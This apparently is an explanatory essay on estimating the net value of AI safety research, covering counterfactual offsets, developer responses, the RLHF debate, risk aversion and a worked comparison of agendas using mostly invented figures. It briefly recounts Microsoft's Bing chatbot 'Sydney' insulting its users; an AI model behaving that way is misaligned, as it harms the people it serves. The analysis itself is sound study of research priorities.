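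None of the weights is negative, so the model can't account for harm. In an invented example, each year of work on the new topic does 0.3 QARYs of harm by advancing capabilities, and each year on the old topic did 0.1. Moving 60 years of work is then worth 60 × (1 − 0.3 + 0.1) = 48 QARYs. If the new topic instead does 1.2 QARYs of harm per year, the programme is worth −6 QARYs. Leaving out harm can also make a programme look worse than it is, because the model assigns no value to drawing a researcher away from ordinary capability work.

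The Center for AI Safety calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and finds that choosing between two plausible views about relevance can change the final estimate more than a thousandfold. A companion analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, uses the same framework and counts only benefits to technical safety research.

### The 2026 career calculator

In 2026, a first-year university student published a calculator that compares a career in AI safety with donations to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for those that save the most lives per dollar. The student tried to make conservative assumptions throughout, so that the result would be a lower bound.

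| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Fall in that risk for each doubling of total research effort | 5% of its current level |
| Work the graduate does before human-level AI arrives | 1.7 adjusted years, out of about 15,000 for the field |
| Share of the work that wouldn't happen otherwise | 30% |
| Expected number of people at stake, including future generations | 90 billion |
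| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 |

Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 gives a relative reduction in risk of 5% × log₂(1 + 1.7/15,000), or about 0.0008%. For a risk of 0.75%, that is 0.06 microdooms, and taking 30% of it leaves 0.018 microdooms. Multiplied by 90 billion people, this is about 1,650 lives, or $6.6 million in donations. The published figure is $13.6 million, so the spreadsheet must handle at least one step differently from its description.

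The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. In May 2026, after a member of the group objected, the student acknowledged that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. A forecast of AI timelines that the student had dated to January 2026 turned out not to exist either. The student left the article as it was, with a warning that other numbers were probably wrong too. The member thought most of the other inputs looked reasonable.

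With a 25% risk, the career is worth about 0.6 microdooms, still only an eightieth of the 49 in the first estimate. Yet the two estimates nearly agree on what a doubling of the field achieves: 1.2 points in the first (20 points spread over 16.6 doublings) and 1.25 in the second (5% of a 25% risk). They differ mainly because the first adds one person to 350 people and the second adds 1.7 years to 15,000 years, which accounts for a factor of 25. The 30% share, the only offset that any of these estimates counts explicitly, accounts for another factor of 3.3, so it matters less than how they measure the size of the field.

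The 30% is the student's own guess, which makes c 0.7. In support, the student cites a large training programme whose applications grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working safety researchers grows only 1.25-fold. The student reads this as a sign that new researchers aren't fully replaceable. These growth rates fit the opposite reading at least as well, since a growing queue of applicants makes a replacement easier to find. The 30% also covers only whether someone else would take the job, not whether a company would have done the same research in its own laboratory.

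One commenter said the calculator's biggest omission was the chance that safety research does net harm. They believed much past research had done so by making AI easier to sell, and that work on today's models may crowd out more important long-term work. The student proposed a 90% chance that each doubling cuts risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%, which would lower the expected effect only from 10% to 8%. The commenter replied that anyone entering the field should first be able to explain why earlier work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it, and that this mattered more than adjusting the inputs. Another reader mentioned a model by the research group Rethink Priorities that allows for harm.

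### What the estimates leave out

| Estimate | Work others would have done | Responses of developers and misusers | Added risk under other threat models | Capability externalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more worker among 350 | No | No | No | No |
| 2022 career table | Discussed, but not in the formula | Discussed, but not in the formula | Discussed, but not in the formula | Discussed, but not in the formula |
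| Center for AI Safety | Partly, through what participants would have researched | No | No | No |
| 2026 calculator | Yes, with a guess of 70% | No | No | No |

An estimate marked "no" for a channel in this table treats that channel as zero. That is a strong assumption for responses, because models and measurements of how developers and misusers respond give values of b from below zero to above 1. Setting b to zero is also why none of the four estimates is negative, since c alone can't change the sign.

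### Comparing research agendas

People who compare research agendas rather than careers mostly rely on judgment. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, asking each which research direction would reduce existential risk the most and whether that direction could backfire.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, was the most popular answer, with six people for it and two against. Seven people stressed regulation and two said they weren't enthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI development and one was against that. So the experts disagreed about whether some agendas do good or harm, as well as how much. The counts don't show how common each view is, because not every topic came up in every interview, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older and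 more pessimistic organisation, took part.

When McLean asked whether a research direction might speed up AI capabilities, participants commonly objected that all useful safety research can do so, and that the alternative is to do none. But even unavoidable harm counts, and its size can differ between agendas. If two agendas each avert 50 microdooms before this harm is counted, and one adds back 10 by speeding up capabilities while the other adds back 40, the first is clearly better.

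Ajeya Cotra, one of the interviewees, did separate the agendas. She thought that work adding power without understanding or control was harmful, and that work adding a lot of understanding was good even if it sped up progress. She compared AI developers to drivers in fog, with gold, spikes and a cliff ahead of them. Clearing the fog lets them steer as well as drive faster. The analogy describes risk compensation with b below 1, and it persuaded McLean that better understanding is good on average. It assumes that the drivers care more about avoiding the cliff than about reaching the gold.

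Some alignment researchers look for methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a model more useful as well as safer. They argue that companies will push ahead regardless, so a method that also improves the product is the most likely to be adopted. Suppose a safety method removes 50 microdooms if companies use it. If it makes the product worse, there is a 20% chance that they will use it, so it removes 10 in expectation. If it makes the product better, the chance is 90%, but using it also adds X microdooms through faster progress, so it removes 0.9 × (50 − X) in expectation. The useful method is better as long as X is below about 39. The argument is sound for small X, but its supporters give no figure for X. They also cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as an early example, and it is the method whose side effects people dispute most.

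One reader summarises *The case for AI safety capacity building work* as arguing that people in technical or policy roles might have more impact by recruiting and training others instead. An estimate of that impact should also include any offsets in the recruits' later work. Training ten people for work with an offset ratio of 1.2 does ten times as much harm as one person doing that work.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

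Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the only case in which people have argued in some detail about the size of an offset. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step towards methods for supervising systems more capable than people. His *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) defends the work against the charge that it sped up dangerous AI.

He argued that researchers can't study harder alignment problems productively until they have tried the basic solutions, and that later proposals build on RLHF. As for the downside, he thought RLHF wasn't yet commercially important, because simpler training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway by the time it was. In a footnote added later, he made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of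 a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared two months after ChatGPT, which made the case of the post's critics much stronger. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where it was published, estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra AI investment and credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano objected that giving every such event this much credit would add up to far more than all the investment there was. They came closer once Habryka explained that he meant $10 billion out of a total of $200 to $500 billion. Christiano then put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka put it at 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly into building very powerful AI and might have started a race between Google and Microsoft.

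At the invented rate of 30 microdooms for each month that dangerous AI arrives earlier, their figures convert as follows.

| Estimate | What it covers | Speed-up | X in microdooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days (taken as 3) | 3 |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 7 to 28 |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | 55 to 110 |
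| Habryka, with half credited to RLHF | RLHF's part in ChatGPT | 4 to 8 weeks | 28 to 55 |

The rows cover different things, so the gap between 3 and 110 is only partly a disagreement. Nobody in the dispute estimated G, so these figures give only a switching value. On Habryka's view, early work on RLHF had to remove at least 28 to 55 microdooms through better alignment to break even.

The disagreement was partly about how much RLHF improved ChatGPT. Christiano's side attributed ChatGPT's success to a free, convenient chat window and to a public that hadn't noticed earlier progress. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and insulted its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the simpler alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough for a product. But others in the thread thought Microsoft had merely trained it badly, since it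 repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not.

A 2026 history of alignment research, *What just happened?*, adds two pieces of evidence for Habryka's view. Human raters preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger, though one reader thought this probably overstated the gain because the training had aimed at pleasing raters. The history also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying of his company's early chatbot, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". These make it hard to believe that RLHF was commercially minor, but they don't show how much safety researchers sped up its arrival.

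That question is about c, and a commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought it undermined the defence. The commenter argued that the work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if not. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the work could be good even if others would not have developed RLHF, since the harm from advancing capabilities can be smaller than the gain. But the commenter was right to apply c to both the benefits and the harms, which doesn't change whether the net effect is positive or negative.

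The exception is when others would have produced the harm on the same date but the benefit later. Christiano said that the point of being early was to start on the next methods. He also conceded that most of those methods hadn't worked well on models of GPT-3's size, and that he had misjudged the size they needed by a factor of about 100. That makes the benefit of being early smaller than he had expected.

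*What just happened?* makes a more general objection to "someone else would have done it". Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on RLHF at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and helped start its language-model work. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. In each case, the "someone else" was mostly another group of researchers who cared about alignment and used the same argument. Two companies that each point to the other's missing safeguard have the same problem. Each group may be right that its own c is close to 1, even though the groups together caused most of the effect. An estimate for the whole community would therefore need a much lower c than an estimate for any one member.

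The history also questions another of Christiano's arguments, about an "overhang". He wrote that if people avoid RLHF, they underestimate what AI can do for longer, so progress is slower now but faster and more abrupt later. He thought such effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. In the formula, this shrinks X. If the overhang cancels 70% of a 10-microdoom speed-up, X is 3. The objection is that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. If they speed up everything, nothing is left to limit progress, and X is close to 10.

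It is still disputed whether faster AI progress has been bad for the world, and *What just happened?* doesn't claim to settle the question. One reader was grateful for the history but asked for an accounting of the harm "using numbers instead of just vibes".

### How GiveWell handles other funders

Estimates for global health charities account for offsetting more carefully. GiveWell puts the cost of saving a life through its top charities at roughly $3,000 to $5,500. It lowers its estimate of a donation's value when it expects the donation to lead a government or another donor to spend less on the same programme, an effect it calls "funging". The adjustment also depends on what the other funder does with the money it saves.

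Suppose a charity saves a life for $4,500, and 20% of each donation replaces money that a government would have given. If the government spends the savings on something a third as effective, each donated dollar achieves 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.87 of its apparent value. The real cost is then about $5,200 per life. (Only the range in the previous paragraph is GiveWell's.)

For AI safety, the same calculation can give a very different answer, because an AI company may spend the money it saves on capabilities. If 20% of a donation replaces company money, and each freed dollar does half as much harm as a safety dollar does good, the donation is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 of its apparent value. If 80% of the donation replaces company money, it is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2. A funder of AI safety can't assume, as a health funder mostly can, that displaced money does some good elsewhere.

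The 2026 calculator makes this kind of adjustment only for charity. If AI soon ends poverty, a child whose life a donor saves today might have been saved anyway. The calculator therefore values donations to GiveWell's charities at 74% of their face value, which raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to about $5,400. It makes no similar deduction for how developers might respond to safety research.

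### Reasons for leaving offsets out

A common defence is that safety researchers are a small part of the AI field. Christiano argues that they therefore account for little of its progress, especially as they aren't trying to speed it up. This is a good reason to expect a small X, but the gross effect of one person's work is small too. With the corrected risk, the 2026 calculator gives a career a gross effect of about 2 microdooms before the 30% share is applied. At the invented rate of 30 microdooms a month, bringing dangerous AI forward by two days would cancel that effect.

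Caution is another motive. The calculator's creator wanted a lower bound and made each included input as pessimistic as seemed reasonable. But a calculation that fixes b and X at zero gives a cautious estimate of the gross effect, not a lower bound on the net effect, however pessimistic its other inputs are. With the calculator's figures, setting b to 1.1 would turn the $13.6 million into a loss of about $1.4 million.

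The choice of unit can also hide an offset. Research years are easier to estimate than changes in existential risk, because an analyst can ask participants what they work on. They work well for comparing two workshops on the same topic, where any harm per research year is probably about the same, but much less well for comparing topics, because the harm can differ and research years don't measure it.

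The most serious reason for leaving out b and X is that nobody knows their values well enough. But the inputs that analysts include are also poorly known. The calculator's creator says that nobody has measured the 5% reduction for each doubling of research, and calls the 30% share a judgment call. Analysts have been willing to guess how much research helps, but not how much of that benefit is lost to responses and side effects.

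## Estimates that allow for doing harm

An analyst who has no figures for b and X can still allow for harm, which the published career estimates don't do. Three guesses are enough: the chance e that a project has any effect, the chance g that an effect is good, and the size h of a harmful effect as a share of a good one. If B is the benefit when things go well, then

expected value = B × e × [g − (1 − g) × h]

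Like c in the net-effect formula, the chance of having an effect scales the result but never changes its sign. The sign depends on g and h, and the project breaks even when h = g/(1 − g).

| Chance that an effect is good | Harm at which the project breaks even, as a multiple of the benefit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 70% | 2.33 |
| 55% | 1.22 |
| 51% | 1.04 |

If the analyst does have ranges for b and X, these guesses follow from them. Suppose G = 100 microdooms, c = 0, X = 20, and b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.5. The net effect is 80 − 100b, which is positive whenever b is below 0.8, so g is 53%. The average gain is then 40 microdooms and the average loss 35, so h is about 0.88. The expected value is only 5 microdooms, a twentieth of the gross effect. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this section unless a source is named.)

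### The cross-cause model and its default values

In November 2023, Rethink Priorities introduced a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that allows for the possibility of harm. It compares spending on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The user enters a range for each input, and the tool draws 150,000 random sets of values from those ranges. In each draw, the project randomly works, does nothing or backfires, whereas a simpler model would multiply the benefit by the chance of success. In some draws, the project causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

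Users of the tool noted that, by default, it gives a very large project against AI misalignment, with a budget of $8 billion to $28 billion, a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If the project does have an effect, the tool assumes that the effect has a 70% chance of being good and that a bad effect would be 30% as large as a good one. When a critic objected to the small chance of success, one of the tool's developers defended the estimate. The introduction to the tool describes the same structure and mentions that, by default, AI projects have a "nontrivial" chance of raising risk.

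With these values, the expected value as a share of the full benefit is

0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.027 × 0.61 = 0.0165

or about 1.6%. Changing only the size of the harm gives this:

| Harm as a multiple of the benefit | Expected value as a share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 (default) | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2.33 | 0 |
| 5 | −2.2% |

The default harm reduces the estimated value by only about an eighth. The size of the estimate depends far more on the chance that the project has any effect, and it becomes negative only if the harm is more than twice the benefit.

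### What the defaults rest on

The defaults are judgments, as the developers acknowledged. One of them asked users to take them all lightly, because the team had concentrated on building a general tool and had not tried to agree on its assumptions. The 97.3% reflects a view that money alone rarely solves such problems. Alignment may be too hard to solve with any budget, or easy enough to solve without the money. If it is somewhere in between, companies and governments still have to adopt the solution. The 70% seems even less specific to AI, since the tool used the same figure for its biosecurity and nanotechnology projects.

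The developer who defended the defaults also thought it plausible that the project should have a higher chance of having an effect and a lower chance of that effect being good, because a few billion dollars will probably change things for better or worse. Suppose the chance of an effect is 20%, the chance that it is good is 55%, and the harm is as large as the benefit. The expected value rises slightly, to 2% of the full benefit, but the chance of doing harm rises from 0.8% to 9%. Two analysts could therefore report nearly the same expected value for projects whose chances of doing harm differ more than tenfold.

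Another user argued that almost any project must change the probability of extinction a little, so the chance of exactly zero effect should be about zero. The user showed how to remove the zeros while keeping the expected value the same. Here, that means a 70% chance of a benefit 2.7% as large as before and a 30% chance of a harm scaled down in the same way, which again comes to 1.6%. A developer replied that the tool records an effect only if the project averts or causes a disaster, so a project that only changes the odds often counts as having none. The two versions are equivalent for anyone who cares only about expected value.

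Rethink Priorities found that when the simulations used 150,000 draws and assumed a long future, the expected value of existential risk work swung between positive and negative from one run to the next. It settled only after billions of draws. This instability comes from the sampling and doesn't show that the sign is unknown, because the formula above gives the sign for fixed inputs. The deeper uncertainty is about the inputs, and more draws can't reduce it.

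The tool also draws each input independently. Suppose two futures are equally likely, a short one worth 1 unit and a long one, in which people settle other star systems, worth 100. Suppose also that a project has an effect, and that the effect would do as much harm if bad as benefit if good. If the chance of a good effect is 70% in either future, the project is worth 0.4 × 50.5, or about 20 units. If the chance is 95% in the short future and 45% in the long one, the average is still 70%, but the project is worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 10, or about −4.6 units. Rethink Priorities warns that such a link between backfire and the speed of space settlement could make the expected value massively negative, though it gives no particular reason to expect one. An estimate in microdooms avoids this problem because it counts every extinction equally, however valuable the lost future would have been.

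### Three kinds of risk aversion

Some people would reject a project with a positive expected value if it might do harm. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy illustrates this with three options. Option A saves 10 people with 99% certainty. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people. Option C has a 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1% chance of killing 1,800, but both probabilities are uncertain. The expected numbers of lives saved are 9.9, 12 and 18. Option C has the highest expected value, but many people would hesitate to choose it.

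Duffy separates three attitudes that could explain the hesitation. People who care most about preventing terrible states of the world have an extra reason to work on existential risk. People who want to make a difference dislike spending money that achieves nothing, and dislike causing harm even more. People who are averse to ambiguity distrust probabilities that are little more than guesses, so they give extra weight to the worst of the plausible estimates.

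Her main method for the second attitude adapts a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. It lists the possible outcomes from worst to best, starts from the worst, and adds each improvement multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) is smaller than p, the good outcomes count for less.

The cross-cause model's defaults show how strong this is. Take r(p) = p^1.5, so that a 4.6% chance of saving 1,000 people is as good as saving 10 for certain. (Expected value alone would require 1%.) The worst outcome is −0.3, the chance of doing at least zero is 99.19%, and the chance of the full benefit is 1.89%:

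−0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9919^1.5 + 1 × 0.0189^1.5 = −0.3 + 0.2964 + 0.0026 = −0.001

The project is now slightly worse than doing nothing. The weight on the benefit has fallen from 1.89% to 0.26%, and the weight on the harm has risen from 0.81% to 1.21%.

This result depends on what counts as an outcome. For the same person, in the version without zeros, where the project always changes the odds a little, the sum is −0.0081 + 0.0351 × 0.7^1.5, or about +0.012. Both versions have the same expected value, 1.6% of the full benefit. The person therefore rejects the project if they value only disasters actually averted, but accepts it if they value lower odds of disaster.

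### When the risky and the conservative project turn negative

Duffy applied these attitudes to two hypothetical types of existential risk project, one "risky" and one "conservative". The risky project has a higher expected value, but it is less likely to have an effect and less certain to do good. She modelled both with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

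The table gives the value per $1,000 as a power of ten, so a score of 3 means a gain of at least 1,000 units and −3 means a loss of at least 1,000. A unit is roughly a year of healthy life, adjusted for the attitude to risk. The table includes the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, for comparison.

| Project | Expected value only | Averse to not averting a disaster (moderate) | Averse to ambiguity about the change in risk (lower) | Averse to ambiguity about the change in risk (higher) | Avoiding the worst |
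|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, long-lasting effects | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 | 4 |
| Conservative, long-lasting effects | 4 | −3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Conservative, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A donor who wants their money to avert a disaster should reject the risky project if they are even slightly risk-averse, and the conservative project if they are moderately so. On Duffy's main method, someone who needs at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the certainty of saving 10 would fund neither. If the donor instead counts lowering the odds of a disaster as an achievement, the conservative project's value stays clearly positive, and the risky one becomes worse than nothing only if they are strongly averse to ambiguity.

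A companion report by Rethink Priorities gives the inputs for twelve projects that cost $100 million each and counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. The table below uses microdooms instead of the report's unit, basis points of risk per billion dollars.

| Scenario | Chance of an effect | Chance that an effect is good | Harm relative to benefit | Benefit if good (microdooms) | Expected effect (microdooms) | Slight aversion to not averting a disaster |
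|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 5 to 50 | 8 | Worse than nothing |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 5 to 50 | 16 | Positive |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 10 to 100 | 32 | Positive |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 0.1 to 0.6 | 50 to 150 | 35 | Worse than nothing |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 0.1 to 1 | 500 to 1,500 | 69 | Worse than nothing |

Scenarios 3 and 4 differ only in the chance that an effect is good. Raising that chance from 55% to 90% doubles the expected effect. Scenarios 6 and 8 have almost the same expected effect, but slight risk aversion is enough to make scenario 8 worse than doing nothing. Showing that a project can't easily backfire therefore makes it look better to cautious funders than showing that it might achieve something enormous.

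Neither report derives the chance of harm from how developers or misusers respond. Duffy describes many of her inputs as guesses or considered judgments, and her calculations leave out each project's indirect effects. The 55% and the 90% are therefore assumptions about b and X in another form. An analyst can use them to see which figures are most important to find out, but they aren't evidence that any real agenda has a 45% chance of doing harm.

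It is also doubtful that a funder should be averse to failing to make a difference, since the people at risk don't benefit from a donor's confidence that the donation mattered. Suppose a thousand donors each consider a separate project with the tool's default values, where the effect is a small change in the probability of catastrophe. If all of them donate, about 19 projects do good and 8 do a smaller amount of harm, so the group almost certainly reduces risk. But each donor who applies the weighting above will refuse. The argument for refusing is stronger if the projects are likely to succeed or fail together, for example because they all depend on whether developers are holding back, since funding more of them then doesn't average out the risk.

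### Adding downside risk to a comparison of agendas

People who compare research agendas rarely write down a chance of harm. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, by Roman Leventov, is a reply to AE Studio, a company that had published a list of neglected approaches to alignment. AE Studio was rating its ideas with a version of the 80,000 Hours framework, which multiplies a problem's neglectedness, scale and solvability. Leventov proposed adding uncertainty about whether the impact would be positive or negative. He cited the risk writer Nassim Taleb's rule that survival requires many bets, each with a limited downside.

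Leventov then applied this to AE Studio's list. Training AI on signals from people's brains seemed to him to invite wireheading, in which a system pursues the reward signal itself instead of what the signal is meant to measure. He thought that spreading brain-computer interfaces without ending up in a dystopia would leave little room for error. He also pointed to at least four posts warning of risks from interpretability.

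He gave no probabilities, so his proposal can flag an agenda but doesn't show how much to lower its score. Multiplying the score by the bracket from the formula, g − (1 − g) × h, would provide that adjustment. Suppose one agenda scores 100 on the usual three factors and another scores 60. If the harm is as large as the benefit (h = 1), and the chance of a good effect (g) is 55% for the first agenda and 90% for the second, their scores become 10 and 48. The usual framework can't produce this reversal, or a negative score, because all its factors are positive.

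Taleb's rule is harder to apply to extinction than to investment, because an investor can stay out of the market and keep the money, while an AI safety funder who makes no grants still faces the risk that others create. Limiting the downside of each project therefore doesn't limit the total downside.

### Odds close to even

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has said he thinks the odds of doing good through work on AI safety are worse than 51 to 49. He believes people always overestimate how robustly good their actions are, and that the odds would move closer to 50% as they learned of more considerations. He still calls AI safety a great and high-impact cause. These views are compatible because a project could do a lot of good or a lot of harm and still have a small average effect. Suppose a career either removes 49 microdooms, as in the estimate for one more worker in a field of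 350, or adds 49. At odds of 51 to 49, it would remove about one microdoom on average. If the chance of doing good were two percentage points lower, it would add about one.

Karnofsky also thinks that anything touching policy has a high chance of doing harm, and that almost all AI work touches policy, because governments look at alignment research to see how solvable the problem is. A researcher could even do harm by annoying the wrong person at the wrong time.

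A 2026 forum post lists ways AI safety work could do harm. Sorting them by the terms of the net-effect formula shows which ones an estimate can already include.

| Possible harm | Where it enters an estimate |
|---|---|
| Misleading or inadequate work creates a false sense of security | b |
| Activism turns people against the cause | b |
| Technical work, talent programmes or publicity speed up AI progress | X |
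| Regulation raises the risk of war, or gives too much power to a few or dangerous tools to many | X |
| Attempts to control AI systems make them hostile | X |
| A larger and more professional field loses its integrity and judgment | Mostly g, for all later work |
| AI systems turn out to matter morally, and measures to control them hurt them | Outside a count of microdooms |

One reader added that safety software often needs extensive access to the systems it protects, so attackers can exploit the software itself, as they have done with security products. Harm from such attacks also belongs in X.

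The person who made the list estimated a 60% chance that AI safety work had been net positive so far, and said that this could easily change. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, a 60% chance of benefit and a 40% chance of harm leave an expected gain of 20% of the benefit. The figure of 60% covers everything the field has done, including its contribution to the founding of several leading AI companies, so it is a poor value of g for a project that has little in common with those cases.

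### Is the sign knowable?

Some critics, including Anthony DiGiovanni, think that nobody has good grounds for precise probabilities such as 51%, 60% or 70% for long-run effects, and that probabilities should be ranges. Suppose an analyst can't rule out any value of g between 40% and 65%, and the harm is as large as the benefit. The expected value then lies anywhere between −20% and +30% of the benefit. On this view, the project is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as doing nothing.

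The last point can be tested by making a small improvement to one option, which should settle the choice if the two are exactly equal. Adding a guaranteed gain of 1% moves the range to between −19% and +31%, which still does not settle it. Philosophers call this complex cluelessness, a situation in which strong considerations point both ways and there is no principled way to weigh them.

The range can widen further depending on what counts as harm. In a long forum debate, the critic worried that alignment work could prevent extinction while raising the chance of an outcome with vast suffering. The other side compared possible futures to a dartboard, where the bullseye is a good future, some areas near it are terrible, and missing the board means a universe without suffering or happiness. On this view, better aim helps if AI will hit the board anyway, but might make things worse if AI would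 otherwise miss it completely. The critic doubted that better aim helps even when AI will hit the board, because landing close to the bullseye without hitting it may be the worst outcome. A count of microdooms can't represent this disagreement, since it treats every future in which humanity survives as equally good.

The defender mainly argued that trying to solve a problem is better than not trying. In the defender's example, two equally skilled teams have an hour to study a new board game, and one reads the rulebook and plans while the other watches television. Anyone would bet on the planners, even though they have no feedback and may have bad ideas. By the same reasoning, we should expect better results if a researcher thinks about what happens when a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI system's memory than if nobody does.

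The example works well for preparation that only the planners use, but less well for published safety research, because other players respond to it. In Trammell's model, the planners' hour of study would lead the organisers to raise the stakes. So the argument gives a reason to expect a positive gross effect but little information about b or X.

The defender had a second argument that deals with this better. A downside should count against a clear benefit only if it is about as specific and strong as the benefit. A vague worry that anything could happen shouldn't count, just as a firefighter doesn't stop to wonder what unforeseen harm a wet wall might do. The critic agreed with the principle but thought that many AI projects do have specific downsides. The dispute then became an empirical one about how much safety work has an identifiable way to do harm. The defender thought most technical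 research is good on some plausible views and harmless on the rest, while the critic thought almost all of it is good on some views and harmful on others. Both expected governance work to be disputed more often.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, had reported a view close to the critic's. Each time he looked into an AI-related project, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good, so he mostly funded the creation of knowledge and the training of talent. That avoids choosing a direction now, but the people whose training he funded will have to choose one later.

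The evidence on developers and misusers favours the firefighter's principle over a general claim of cluelessness, because the known harms arise under particular conditions. Safety work that lets a restrained company release a stronger model has a specific downside, while monitoring that a company adds to systems it would run anyway has a much smaller one. An analyst can't put a precise number on either downside, but can often say which kind of work is more likely to do harm.

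Ranges don't remove the arbitrary element either, because somebody has to choose the ends, and 40% is no easier to justify than 70%. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its own distributions may give a false sense of capturing ignorance when they only replace it with something somewhat arbitrary. When the results run from negative to positive, a range is still less misleading than a single number because it shows the reader that the sign depends on a choice.

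### Why two ranges across zero do not rank two agendas

Suppose one agenda averts between −20 and 60 microdooms on net, and another between −5 and 15. A funder who judges by the worst case prefers the second, while one who judges by the best case or the midpoint prefers the first. The ranges alone don't determine which rule to use. The midpoint is no better justified than the other two unless the analyst thinks every value in the range is equally likely, which people who insist on ranges usually refuse to say.

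Ranges also don't show what the agendas have in common. Let t, from 0 to 1, be how strongly developers respond to safer technology, and suppose three agendas cost the same.

| Agenda | Net effect in microdooms | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 − 50t | −20 to 30 |
| B | 20 − 50t | −30 to 20 |
| C | −20 + 50t | −20 to 30 |

The ranges of A and B overlap almost completely, and both cross zero. But A is 10 microdooms better than B whatever t is, so a funder who has to choose between them should choose A, though A may still be worse than doing nothing. A and C have identical ranges, but A is better if t is below 0.5 and C is better if it is above. To rank two agendas, the analyst has to calculate the range of the difference between them, using the same value of t for both. If that range lies entirely on one side of zero, the ranking is clear even when the sign of each agenda's effect is not.

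Splitting the money can also help. If A and C each get half the money and each achieves half as much, the total is 15 − 25t − 10 + 25t = 5 microdooms for every value of t. The split is therefore certain to do some good, although either agenda alone could do harm. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* argues more generally that aversion to risk or to ambiguity can each be a good reason for a donor to divide money among charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. The split between A and C works only because they respond to t in opposite ways. Splitting the money between A and B would still lose 25 microdooms if developers responded as strongly as possible.

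## A worked comparison of three research agendas

Suppose a funder can spend the same sum on one of three research agendas. Misuse safeguards are filters and monitoring that stop people from using a model to do harm. Alignment training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, shapes how current models behave. Alignment theory is the search for methods that would still work on far more capable future systems. The net-effect formula, (1 − c) × [G × (1 − b) − X], puts all three on one scale. The inputs are invented for illustration.

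| Agenda | G | c | b | X | Net effect (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | 100 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.3 × (50 − 10) = 12 |
| Alignment training of present models | 80 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.4 × (56 − 20) = 14.4 |
| Alignment theory for later systems | 30 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 × (24 − 2) = 19.8 |

The net ranking is the reverse of the gross ranking. Safeguards have more than three times the gross effect of theory but the smallest net effect. Responses and side effects narrow the gaps without changing the order, since the brackets come to 40 for safeguards, 36 for alignment training and 22 for theory. The order changes because of c, as these inputs assume that companies would build most safeguards and do most alignment training for commercial reasons, but would do hardly any theory.

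### Where the ranking turns

If c is only 0.3 for safeguards and training, they are worth 28 and 25.2 microdooms. Theory is still worth 19.8, so the ranking matches the gross one again. Safeguards are worth more than theory when (1 − c) × 40 is more than 19.8, which means c is below about 0.5. Training is worth more than theory when c is below 0.45. The choice between safeguards and theory therefore depends on whether companies would have done half of the safeguards work themselves or 70% of it, and nobody can measure c that precisely.

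The analyst can find a break-even for every other input by moving one at a time.

| Input | Value used | Safeguards overtake theory if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards: G | 100 | above 152 |
| Safeguards: c | 0.7 | below 0.5 |
| Safeguards: b | 0.5 | below 0.24 |
| Safeguards: X | 10 | below −16 |
| Theory: G | 30 | below 19 |
| Theory: c | 0.1 | above 0.45 |
| Theory: b | 0.2 | above 0.49 |
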